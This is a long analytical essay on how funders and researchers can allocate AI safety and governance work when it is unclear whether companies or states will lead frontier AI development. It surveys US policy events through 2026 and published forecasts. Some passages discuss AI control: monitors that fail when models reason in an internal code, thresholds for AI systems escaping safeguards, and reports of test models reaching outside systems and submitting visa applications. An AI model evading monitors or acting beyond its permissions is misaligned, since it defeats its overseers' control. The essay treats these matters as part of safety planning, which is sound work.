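# Allocating AI Alignment and Governance Work When It Is Unclear Whether Companies or States Will Lead Development

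## The allocation problem and the ideas it uses

People who fund or carry out safety work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) choose their projects before they know whether companies or states will lead its development. Suppose a foundation can fund one more team and has three proposals. A company-policy team would help AI companies improve their rules for testing new models and deciding whether to release them. A clearance team would recruit safety specialists and take them through government security vetting, so that a state AI project could hire them immediately if one started. A methods team would develop and test techniques for keeping AI systems under human control, and publish them for anyone to use.

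Which team is the best use of the foundation's money depends on whether companies or a government will lead AI development, which is uncertain. Companies currently build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. As long as they do, better company rules affect real decisions, and specialists with clearances have no government project to join. If a government took over, much of the advice to companies would go to executives who no longer had the final say, and people with both technical skill and a clearance might be worth more than anything else the foundation could have funded. The methods would be of some use either way, provided whoever was in charge adopted them.

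The *development regime* is the arrangement for deciding what frontier AI to build, who may see it and when to release it. In a *private-led regime*, companies make those decisions under ordinary law and voluntary commitments. In a *state-led regime*, a government makes them, whether or not it owns the companies. The value of *company work* depends on companies being in charge, and the value of *state-project work* depends on a government being in charge. *Portable work* is work that whoever is in charge can use. The foundation's three proposals each fit a different one of these categories, though real proposals seldom fit just one.

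### The work, and who decides on it

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes alignment work as the search for ways to build AI that follows human wishes, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control, even when current methods stop working on future models. A typical project might train a model with a deliberate hidden flaw and test whether an inspection technique finds it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides the wider field of technical safety research into four areas: assessing risks, developing systems that meet a specification, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient to failures that still occur. Alignment work broadly covers the first three, while the fourth overlaps with governance.

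Governance work deals with the people and institutions around the systems. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call from the largest philanthropic funder in the field, lists technical AI governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. Technical governance includes work such as finding out how an inspector could check what a data center is doing. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* describes research that clarifies the problem, identifies the means available for governing it, or proposes concrete policies. Whether work counts as alignment or governance doesn't determine which regime it suits. An alignment technique that only works with one company's internal tools is company work, while a standard test for dangerous capabilities, which is a governance product, can carry over between regimes as easily as any algorithm.

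Philanthropic funders are the freest to choose among these options. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks their expected giving, which totals about $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of this, and the OpenAI Foundation is second with $250 million. The OpenAI Foundation also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has an interest in who runs the industry.

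Governments also allocate money, sometimes through funds shared with companies and philanthropies. UK AISI's Alignment Project has given its first 60 grants from a fund of £27 million, and its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Companies allocate their own researchers and chips. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind concentrates on measures that fit into current development and leaves out slower foundational research, because nobody knows how much time there is before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. However, companies and governments mostly plan for a world in which they are in charge, and a company has little reason to fund work that prepares for someone else to take over.

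Individual researchers also allocate their careers. Unlike a foundation, which can put 60 percent of its money in one place and 40 percent in another, a researcher usually has to take one job.

### What is scarce

Money was the obvious constraint a few years ago, but funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). According to the same post, the funder's main constraint is staff time, and the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

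A grantmaker there had made the point more strongly that spring in a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The grantmaker wrote that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. One commenter, who had evaluated grants for another fund, disagreed and could name five organizations that could absorb an extra $10 million. The grantmaker replied that some such groups want money from other funders, some of their plans fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, and some are waiting in a queue that nobody has time to work through. So organizations still run short of money, but partly because too few people can judge where it should go. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, finds that senior people are scarce, but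 also that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable.

A grant also can't always buy computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company in which safety research, capability research and paying customers compete for the same chips. Safety research starts with 5 percent of the computing power, a figure Gan assumes rather than measures. Real companies do face this competition, and an outside team with a good idea but no access to large models may have to wait for someone inside a company to try it.

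Legislators and ministers will focus on AI for a few weeks after an incident and then move on. Calendar time is the one input nobody can increase, so a group without a draft ready by then will miss its chance.

All this means the foundation is dividing skilled people's time as well as money. It may have the money for all three teams, but only the same four senior people as plausible leaders for any of them. A specialist who spends two years getting through vetting is unavailable to the methods team during that time.

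### Why the regime matters, and why the choice can't simply wait

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, illustrates how much the useful research questions change with the regime. It sorts about 400 of them by the course AI development might take. If companies carry on under light regulation, the questions include how governments could help them protect their models from theft, or slow the race between them. If the United States runs a national project, they include what safety research the project should prepare for its AI systems to do, and how its leaders would notice that their strategy had become too dangerous. Other lists cover an international halt, a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects, and questions that are useful on most courses, such as how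 the cost of running AI will change. MIRI concentrates on the halt because it considers every other course unacceptably dangerous. The agenda is still a very good source of questions for a funder who doesn't share that view, but it doesn't provide a way to split a budget among them.

Work on state projects can be quite specific. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) supposes that the US government directly controls AGI development, without taking a position on how likely that is. The proposals include a board with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model, a dissent channel that must resolve safety disputes rather than just record them, and an emergency line to the top of government, modelled on the cable system US agencies use for urgent threats. While companies lead development, there is no one to act on most of these proposals.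 But Hastings-Woodhouse also looks to companies' safety frameworks for precedents on how often a project should test its models, so some work aimed at companies may be useful to a government project.

It is unclear whether to plan for AI development led by companies or by states. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) thinks most democracies are unlikely to seize AI companies outright, but expects state control to increase gradually through equity stakes, subsidies and government contracts.

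Waiting to allocate work until it is clear whether companies or states will lead probably leaves too little time to prepare. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reject waiting for experts to agree on when AGI will arrive, since the disagreement may last until events settle it. Who will lead could become clear sooner, because a statute or an executive order is a public event, but preparation is slow. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare to regulate AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is unmistakable has probably started too late. Coefficient Giving makes the same point about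 nonprofits, which need calendar time to hire and plan, and concludes that resources now are worth more to them than resources in two years. A foundation that postpones the decision is also making an allocation, because its existing grantees carry on while nobody new gets vetted.

Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest forecasts many preparations wouldn't be ready in time anyway. That is a reason against slow projects, quite possibly including the clearance team, but not against deciding.

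Winter and Bullock's answer to the allocation problem is that governments should spend almost without limit on keeping their options open, because the stakes far exceed any realistic cost. Perhaps governments should, but a foundation short of senior people can't do the same and has to turn down some work.

### Six ideas from outside AI

A market stall can illustrate the concepts the decision needs. A trader sells strawberries outdoors on Saturdays and does well in dry weather and badly in rain. The *expected value* of a Saturday is the average of the possible takings, weighted by their probabilities. The trader may never take exactly that amount on any Saturday. If rain becomes more likely, the expected value falls.

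*Diminishing returns* set in when each further unit spent on the same thing adds less than the one before. A market stall might sell its first crate of strawberries to people who came for them, and its tenth at half price at closing time. Diminishing returns are a large part of the case for splitting a budget even when one team looks best.

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and sometimes nobody has reliable ones. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which experts or the people affected don't know, or can't agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. A trader with fifty years of local rainfall records faces ordinary risk, but would face deep uncertainty after moving the stall to a town where the council may close the square and nobody agrees on how the council makes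 decisions. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that under such conditions advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

*Regret*, in the technical sense, is the gap between the result of a choice and the result of the best choice for those circumstances. If it rains and the trader has only strawberries, the regret is the extra money the trader would have made by selling hot soup. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses regret to compare climate policies across 100 models without assuming that any one of them is true.

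A *hedge* is spending that does well when the rest of the budget does badly. The soup is a hedge against rain. It can be worth stocking even if it loses a little money on average, at least for a trader who couldn't survive three wet weekends in a row. The clearance team would be a hedge for a foundation whose other grants all assume that companies stay in charge. The methods team wouldn't quite be one, because a government takeover wouldn't make its work more valuable.

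A *real option* is the ability, but not the obligation, to start, expand, switch or stop a project later. The trader might pay a small fee to reserve a pitch in the covered market and take it up only if the square closes. *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (2023) describes real options as small investments that give an organization future flexibility. The foundation might similarly pay two people to learn how security vetting works and whom to recruit, and leave the full clearance team for later.

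### Three questions, and a thin literature

The foundation's decision depends on three questions. Which work keeps its value if the regime changes? How should the foundation divide its effort among the kinds of work if it trusts someone's estimate of the odds, and how should it do so if it trusts none? How much would it gain by waiting, after subtracting the harm of starting late from the benefit of knowing more?

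The tools for answering these questions are old. Hedging and options come from finance, diminishing returns and much of the theory of regret come from economics, and the methods for deep uncertainty come from policy analysis, much of it done at RAND. People have begun to apply these tools to AI, but mostly to decisions other than this one. Gan applies regret to a regulator who must set a rule for safety compute before knowing how safety research works, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also treats the productivity of safety research as the unknown. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) uses real options to study when businesses should adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues separate investments that are useful in every scenario from those that only make sense on a particular timeline. This is very close to the distinction between portable work and the rest, but their scenarios differ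 in when AGI arrives, not in who builds it. Coefficient Giving also writes about teams that hedge across timelines.

Most priority-setting within the field has taken a different approach. *Expert Survey* (2025) had specialists rate 105 areas of technical research and ranked them by importance multiplied by tractability. This is a sensible start, but an area that would be vital under a government project and nearly useless under companies gets a middling score, so readers can't distinguish it from an area that would be middling under either.

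On the policy side, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making, RAND's procedure for testing plans against many possible futures to find where they fail. Mengesha also wants companies and governments to file their crisis plans in advance so that others can see the gaps. The paper focuses on what happens when prevention fails and does not discuss how to divide research effort between regimes. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes a consultancy that would run such tests for AI governance think tanks, and reports that no one is known to do this at present.

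## Who controls frontier AI development now, and who might later

Companies still make the main decisions about frontier AI. During 2026, however, the US government restricted access to one company's model, arranged to test others before release, and got six companies to promise outside audits. It didn't need to own any of the companies to do this, so ownership is a poor guide to who controls development. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 analysis in the Cairo Review, treats nationalization as a question of who holds the models, who controls access to them, and who has the final say on their release.

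### Five decision rights

Five decision rights describe a regime well enough for planning safety work. Whoever controls *release* can launch, delay or withdraw a model. Whoever controls *access* decides who may use a model before the public does, or instead of the public. Whoever controls *information* decides who hears about training runs, test results and accidents, and who may publish them. Whoever controls *computing power* allocates the chips, and whoever controls *staffing* decides who may work on the models and what vetting they need. Most of these rights eventually affect outside safety researchers, who need a model to study, chips to run it on and permission to publish.

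Different people can hold different rights. Buying a tenth of a company's shares without taking a board seat gives a government none of the five, but a legal veto over releases gives it perhaps the most important one, even if it owns no shares.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 forecasting study from the think tank IAPS, counts a project as government-led only if the government both decides when to start and stop training and acquires the finished model to use as it sees fit. Under this definition, a company's project isn't government-led if the White House receives daily reports on the training run and could halt it, but never acquires the model. A law requiring companies to hand over a copy of any militarily important model wouldn't make their projects government-led either, because it would give the government no power over training.

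The table sets out a range of regimes by who typically holds each right.

| Regime | Release | Access to models | Information | Computing power | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | Company | Company picks its customers | Company publishes what it chooses, within ordinary law | Company buys it | Company |
| Soft nationalization | Company, but the government can test first and sometimes delay | Government gets early access and can restrict some users | Company reports tests and accidents to the government | Company, with government priority in a crisis | Company, with security vetting for some posts |
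| Single national project | Government | Government | Mostly secret | Government | Government hires or vets everyone |
| International project | Member states jointly | Member states, under shared rules | Member states share it | Member states pool it | Member states send staff |
| Agreed halt | Nobody releases a more capable model | Existing models only | Inspectors check compliance | States cap and monitor it | Researchers move to other work |

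Soft nationalization covers the widest part of this range, from a company volunteering its models for government tests to a company needing permission for every large training run. The last two rows look unlikely for now. On June 4, 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9 percent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029, and a full halt would require much more than that. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly including China. As The Cairo Review describes it, the body would supervise and coordinate, which is much less than building AI together.

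### The soft nationalization argument

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Many people pictured something like the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The soft nationalization argument, also from 2024, was partly a response to that picture.

It starts from the same premise, that AI will matter so much for military power and for the American lead over China that the government will intervene. But a takeover would be very costly. Several of the companies that own frontier AI labs are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business. Shareholders would sue, and many policymakers believe competition keeps the United States ahead. The government also has cheaper tools. It can demand reports, station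 officials inside companies, require security clearances, approve training runs in advance, or take a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions. So the government would probably respond to each security worry with whatever tools resolved it, add more as new worries arose, and keep nationalization as a last resort.

A weakness of the argument is its long list of tools. The list includes ordinary government contracts and accident reporting, which are common in many industries that nobody calls nationalized. If those count, almost any future would confirm the prediction. A fairer test is whether the right to make a decision has moved from a company to the government.

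### The American record, 2023 to 2026

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president direct private industry for national defense. In 2023 President Biden used it to make developers of powerful models share information with the government, including safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. The Commerce Department began writing rules to require regular reports. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which shows that a government can also give up powers it has claimed over developers.

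The next dispute was over how the government could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had put them into classified government systems but excluded two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon reportedly objected to these exclusions. The Cairo Review presents the conflict as one over who sets the limits on a tool the military has come to need, and predicts that the state's position will harden once a model becomes indispensable.

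Anthropic then chose to limit access to Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities. It judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. By early June, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic had conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That goes a little too far, since a company can think a product dangerous and still think itself the best judge of who should have it. But the concession makes it harder to object when a government wants a say in that decision.

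In late May the administration pulled back an executive order on the release of frontier models, and in June it issued a slightly modified version. The June order doesn't require companies to get a license, but they can volunteer to give the government access to a model during a 30-day period before release, with classified tests and confidentiality protections. Several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect this access whether or not the law requires it.

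The government also ordered a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. They offered no evidence or specifics, and Anthropic said the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had reportedly raised the concern. This is the clearest case so far of a company losing control of a release decision, and The Cairo Review found it unclear who had the authority to make it. Officials, intelligence agencies and cloud providers seem to have improvised.

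In early June Trump also expressed interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI companies. His administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentioned "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The Cairo Review reads the phrase as a sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

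Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models under test had reached outside systems. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a vague reference to future laws and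 quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the pact only "a start".

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, lead it, with Emil Michael of the defense department and Scott Kupor as vice chairs (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In its first action, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any such rogue behavior. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

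The task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day window that ends around February 12, 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on biosecurity, the control of models and risks to critical infrastructure. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other failures, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

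On December 3, the task force and the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) set deadlines for the accord. Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The commitment on boards is weaker. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by that same January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges were still voluntary on December 6, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that there is a deadline for hiring the auditors but none for them to finish their work.

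### How the argument has held up

The 2024 argument was broadly right. Government control has grown in response to particular incidents, the companies remain in private hands, and several of the predicted tools, including early government access to models and incident reporting, are in use or being developed. The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is already under way and expects it to proceed in stages. The government first seeks information about what companies are doing, then requires its permission for some releases, and later draws companies into classified work and directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those stages fail or there is a crisis.

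By the stricter test, control has shifted less toward the government. In 2026 the government mostly gained information, much of it by request. Companies kept control of computing power and hiring, and of release decisions except in the Fable 5 case. The government hasn't adopted the stronger tools on the list, such as licensing, board seats and advance approval of training runs, and the June order rejected licensing outright. The September accord shifts control slightly toward companies by letting them choose and pay their own auditors.

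The process has also been more informal than the argument implied. The administration has relied on meetings, expectations and public pressure rather than choosing among the legal powers the argument described. Informal control can grow quickly because no legislature has to vote on it, and it can disappear just as quickly when officials lose interest or leave.

### China

The Cairo Review describes China's control over its leading AI companies as "state steering", whereas many Americans assume that Beijing could nationalize them overnight or effectively already has. Chinese authorities can review companies' security, require them to register their models, direct state purchasing, allocate computing power and give informal instructions that companies are unwise to ignore. With these tools, the authorities have little need to seize the companies.

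Seizing a company could also backfire, because the best Chinese AI companies depend on elite engineers, open research networks, paying customers and freedom to experiment. A company that lost its best researchers after a takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Chinese policy documents emphasize attracting talent and supporting private firms, and a 2025 law reaffirmed private companies' place in the economy. The Cairo Review predicts that even in a crisis, Beijing would begin with tighter licensing, a stronger Communist Party presence inside companies and mandatory government access.

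The Chinese state has more say over information, release and computing power than the American government does, while companies keep much of the control over staff and research. An observer waiting for a change of ownership could therefore miss a state-led regime in China altogether. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA. This contrast is unexpected, but it shouldn't carry much weight, because absence of evidence counts for less in a system as closed as China's.

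The two countries' approaches also affect each other. Chinese analysts have taken the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the US government won't let a company's values override national security. American analysts often treat the Chinese government's steering of AI companies as nationalization. Each government can then cite the other's moves as a reason to tighten its own control.

### What forecasters expect

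Published odds of a government takeover range from 4 to 40 percent, largely because the questions differ. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers a takeover of any US AI company or project before 2029. Forecasters put the probability at 20 percent in October 2025 and 23 percent on June 4, 2026, before the accord, the task force and the December deadlines.

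Prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, use other wordings. Octagon AI reproduced a market from the exchange Kalshi on "operational control" of any private AI company or project. Two markets on Manifold, which uses play money, concern single companies: *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* and *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*. Solflare's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?* gives Kalshi's rule for equity stakes, and Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025) covers only the right to veto.

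| What would have to happen | By | Chance | Forecast made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government control of any US AI company or project | End of 2028 | 23% | June 2026 | Metaculus |
| Operational control of any private AI company or project | End of 2029 | 40% | June 2026 | Octagon AI |
| Direct, dominant managerial authority over OpenAI or its major technologies | End of 2029 | 21% | February 2026 | Manifold |
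| Direct management of Anthropic, or power to override its leaders on core decisions, including deployment | End of 2027 | 14% | April 2026 | Manifold |
| Formal government veto over deploying frontier AI | End of 2027 | 10% | June 2025 | Metaculus |
| Federal ownership of shares or equivalent rights in OpenAI (loans and bonds don't count) | End of 2026 | 20% | March 2026 | Solflare |
| A government-led project builds and acquires the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold | 2035, if US developers get there first | 34% | 2025 | *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* |
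| The same, after the government nationalizes a company partway through | As above | 4% | 2025 | *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* |

The 40 percent figure is the least reliable. Only 419 contracts had traded, and in April the price fell nine points and recovered two days later for no obvious reason. The market on Anthropic was also tiny.

Whether the government takes a stake in an AI company is nearly independent of whether it controls the company. A small shareholding with no special rights would resolve the stake market as yes without affecting release decisions. The government can also affect those decisions without owning shares, as it did with the Fable 5 restriction. It is less clear whether that restriction would count as control. A strict judge would say no, because the government ran nothing and restricted only one model for a time. But Manifold's wording on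 Anthropic includes the power to override its leaders on deployment, and a lenient judge might decide that officials had just used that power. Prices for stakes also move a lot. On July 14, 2026, Accrue listed a federal stake in OpenAI at 16 percent and one in Anthropic, which had fallen 24.5 points, at 20 percent.

The IAPS study is the most useful of these for someone dividing a budget, because it covers both who decides on training and who ends up with the model. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy spent three hours on these questions. They looked at 35 earlier American innovations, made private estimates, discussed them, and estimated again. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects in this set but 23 percent of the AI developments, so the history supports quite different answers depending on which past projects frontier AI most resembles.

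The average estimate of the chance that the government leads was 34 percent, with the forecasters at 28 and the policy experts at 40. Most of that 34 percent came from arrangements in which companies build the AI, either in a government-led consortium of labs (14 percent) or as a single private contractor (9 percent). A government lab and a nationalized company got 4 percent each, and legal compulsion of a company got 3. A seized company, which "nationalization" may bring to mind, therefore accounts for about an eighth of the total.

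The participants' average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent, and discussion barely changed their estimates. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* takes this as a sign that the uncertainty is hard to resolve, and recommends preparing for both government-led and private development. The estimates predate the government's actions in 2026 and apply to only one milestone. Some participants thought the government might not notice that milestone, because AI progress is fast and a tenfold speed-up in research wouldn't look dramatic from outside.

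### The case for state control, and against it

People who want more state control argue that decisions with military consequences belong to the government, which is accountable for national security. On this view, a supplier shouldn't be able to veto a lawful use of its product, and officials can't manage a danger they hear about only after a company has created it. They can also point to the atomic bomb and other ambitious technologies whose development the government drove.

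Opponents of government control reply that the government lacks the expertise to run frontier AI development and that competition has produced the American lead. Discretionary control could also push foreign customers toward downloadable Chinese models, which Washington can't withdraw. Rival states may see each step toward government control as preparation for war. Some safety advocates have reasons to support both sides. They want mandatory testing, which requires a stronger state, but a state with that power could also overrule a company's refusal to build autonomous weapons. Deciding whether to fund efforts to shift development toward companies or the state is separate from preparing for both outcomes.

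### Reducing the range to two regimes

A foundation can't estimate the value of every project under every arrangement in the range above. The simplest useful division is into two regimes, private-led and state-led. The foundation can classify an arrangement by asking who has the final say when a company and the government disagree about building or releasing a model. By that test, the United States in December 2026 is private-led, with the Fable 5 restriction as an exception. A government-led consortium would be state-led even if every member stayed privately owned.

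The most important omission from a two-regime model is the middle of the range, where privately owned companies work like defense contractors, with clearances, classified projects and mandatory reporting. The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will stay there. In that case, the foundation's company-policy team would still advise people with real influence, and specialists from its clearance team could find work inside the companies. With only two regimes, each team looks very valuable in one and nearly useless in the other, so the calculation will tend to exaggerate how much depends on guessing the regime correctly.

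The reduction also treats the government as a single actor. The IAPS participants put the chance that a government-led project would be under military or intelligence control at 46 percent, and under a civilian department at 54 percent. Outside researchers would probably find a civilian department much easier to work with. The reduction also ignores changes of regime partway through development and leaves out China. It drops the international project and the agreed halt, too. Both may be unlikely, but omitting them undervalues work on verifying an agreement between states, which would be most useful in those cases.

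## Why the same work is worth more under one regime than another

Safety research only helps if somebody building frontier AI hears of the result, wants it and has time to use it. A change of regime can affect all three even if the research stays the same. Suppose the foundation's methods team is building a monitor, a program that watches what an AI agent does and raises an alarm when the agent seems to be working against its instructions. The monitor's value depends on whether the team can test it on the strongest models, whether it reaches the people building them, and whether those people want it. It also depends on whom the builders may hire, how much time they can spend on safety, and how many of them there are.

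### Access and secrecy

The team needs a model to test the monitor on. As long as companies sell access to their best models, a small outside group can buy it. A closed state project would shut out nearly all such groups. The team could carry on with older models, but its results would then matter only if they also held for stronger ones, which gets harder to assume over time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a condensed version of a safety plan for a leading AI company, recommends testing safeguards in conditions closer and closer to the model's actual use as AI becomes dangerous. Outsiders can do the early, general testing anywhere, but only someone with access to the real model can do the rest.

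Published research still has some value when development is secret, because people on a closed project can use it. A government can forbid its staff to discuss their work, but it has little reason to forbid them to read. If the methods team publishes its monitor with the code and test results, an engineer on a classified project can download it and try it on a secret model the same afternoon, without ever telling anyone outside.

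Researchers outside a secret project lose the feedback they would normally get about which failures it is seeing and whether their methods caught them. Suppose an outside team develops a monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. If the project then builds models that reason in an internal code instead of words, the monitor stops working, and the team may spend two more years improving it because nobody is allowed to tell them. Published work probably loses value slowly at first and then quickly, as the secret systems become less like the public ones. It also depends on someone inside the project who knows the literature and has time to try things.

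A closed project also loses outside criticism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI developers should publish nearly everything about how they train their models. He argued that this would improve safety research and let outsiders see whether a developer was being reckless. But *Total research transparency would be nice*, which argues for the policy, concedes that it would wipe out very valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* pointed out that such openness is close to the opposite of protecting a project from hackers, and that nobody can take back a published secret.

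Secrecy lowers the value of outsiders' safety work by cutting them off from the models, but it may raise the value of insiders' work by protecting the lead that gives them time to be careful. The first effect matters much more to a foundation that funds outside researchers.

Private ownership makes access possible, but the company still has to grant it, and private companies keep secrets too. Commenters on *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) expected information to flow badly between teams in any fast-moving company with more than a thousand people. One also worried that automation would let a company's leaders run a secret superintelligence project with a tiny trusted group, in which case even the company's own safety staff would be outsiders.

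### What the builders will use, and whom they will hire

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, distinguishes four situations by how much support safety work gets from the developer:

- In the *safety case* regime, the developer wants good evidence that the risk is low. Shlegeris takes this to mean less than a 1 percent chance that its AI systems escape during their first year of use, and less than 5 percent if they are trying hard to defeat the safeguards.
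- A *rushed reasonable developer* takes the danger seriously but is in too much of a hurry to handle it carefully.
- A *rushed unreasonable developer* is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an *existential war*, the developer minds defeat by the enemy as much as a takeover by AI, so it will accept very large risks.

Most of *Ten people on the inside* is about one version of the unreasonable developer, a company where only ten employees are seriously worried about losing control of AI. They have perhaps 3 percent of the computing power, and they keep their jobs as long as letting them work is less trouble than firing them. Their safety measures have to use few resources and can't slow anyone else down. The company might tolerate a monitor that the ten can run by themselves, but probably not a rule that every engineer must get a colleague's approval before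 starting an AI agent.

A commenter with experience at Google thought even this was too hopeful, since almost everything useful affects other people's work. The commenter guessed that the ten would get more like 0.3 percent of the computing power, but thought they could still do useful work with it. The commenter also conceded that checking the company's internal use of AI after the fact might be feasible. So the methods team's monitor passes a fairly harsh test, as long as it takes little computing power to run.

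Giving a good method away doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The *Distillation* expects that competitors who are racing hard will refuse an alignment method that slows them down a lot. It considers whether a responsible leader should stop racing, let itself be overtaken, put everything into safety research and pass the results to whoever is now ahead. The new leader might ignore the results, and chief executives would be very unlikely to agree to the plan.

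Hiring rules matter because researchers know a lot that never gets into their papers. Someone who built a monitor knows which alarms to ignore and which settings break it. A company can hire that person. A national project that took only citizens with security clearances could not hire a foreign researcher and would have to wait for anyone still being vetted, though it could read all their publications. Companies can also exclude people. Another of Shlegeris's commenters feared that companies would come to see staff who worry about misalignment as troublemakers and stop hiring them.

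Some research is only open to people in certain jobs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the MIRI research agenda, identifies projects that suit government staff, such as gathering intelligence on foreign AI projects, and others that suit developers, such as judging how well the top companies protect their models from theft. If the government took control of AI development, most of the developer projects would move into government too, and some of the people now doing them might not be allowed to continue.

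### How much time a lead buys

A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend almost six months on safety and still be first. A two-year research project is no use to that developer, however good the research is.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), also at Redwood, bases a set of plans on five situations, each with less political will than the one before. Political will here means how willing those in charge are to give up speed and money for safety. Several of the plans end in a *handoff*, in which people leave AI systems to make the next generation of AI safe and to take most of the strategic decisions.

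| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Work it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Very large investment in safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading company will spend its lead on safety | 2–9 months | Fast work on misalignment, then a handoff that may be rough |
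| D | A small team inside the company cares | Almost none | Getting safety research out of AI with little computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody in charge is trying | None | Building political will |

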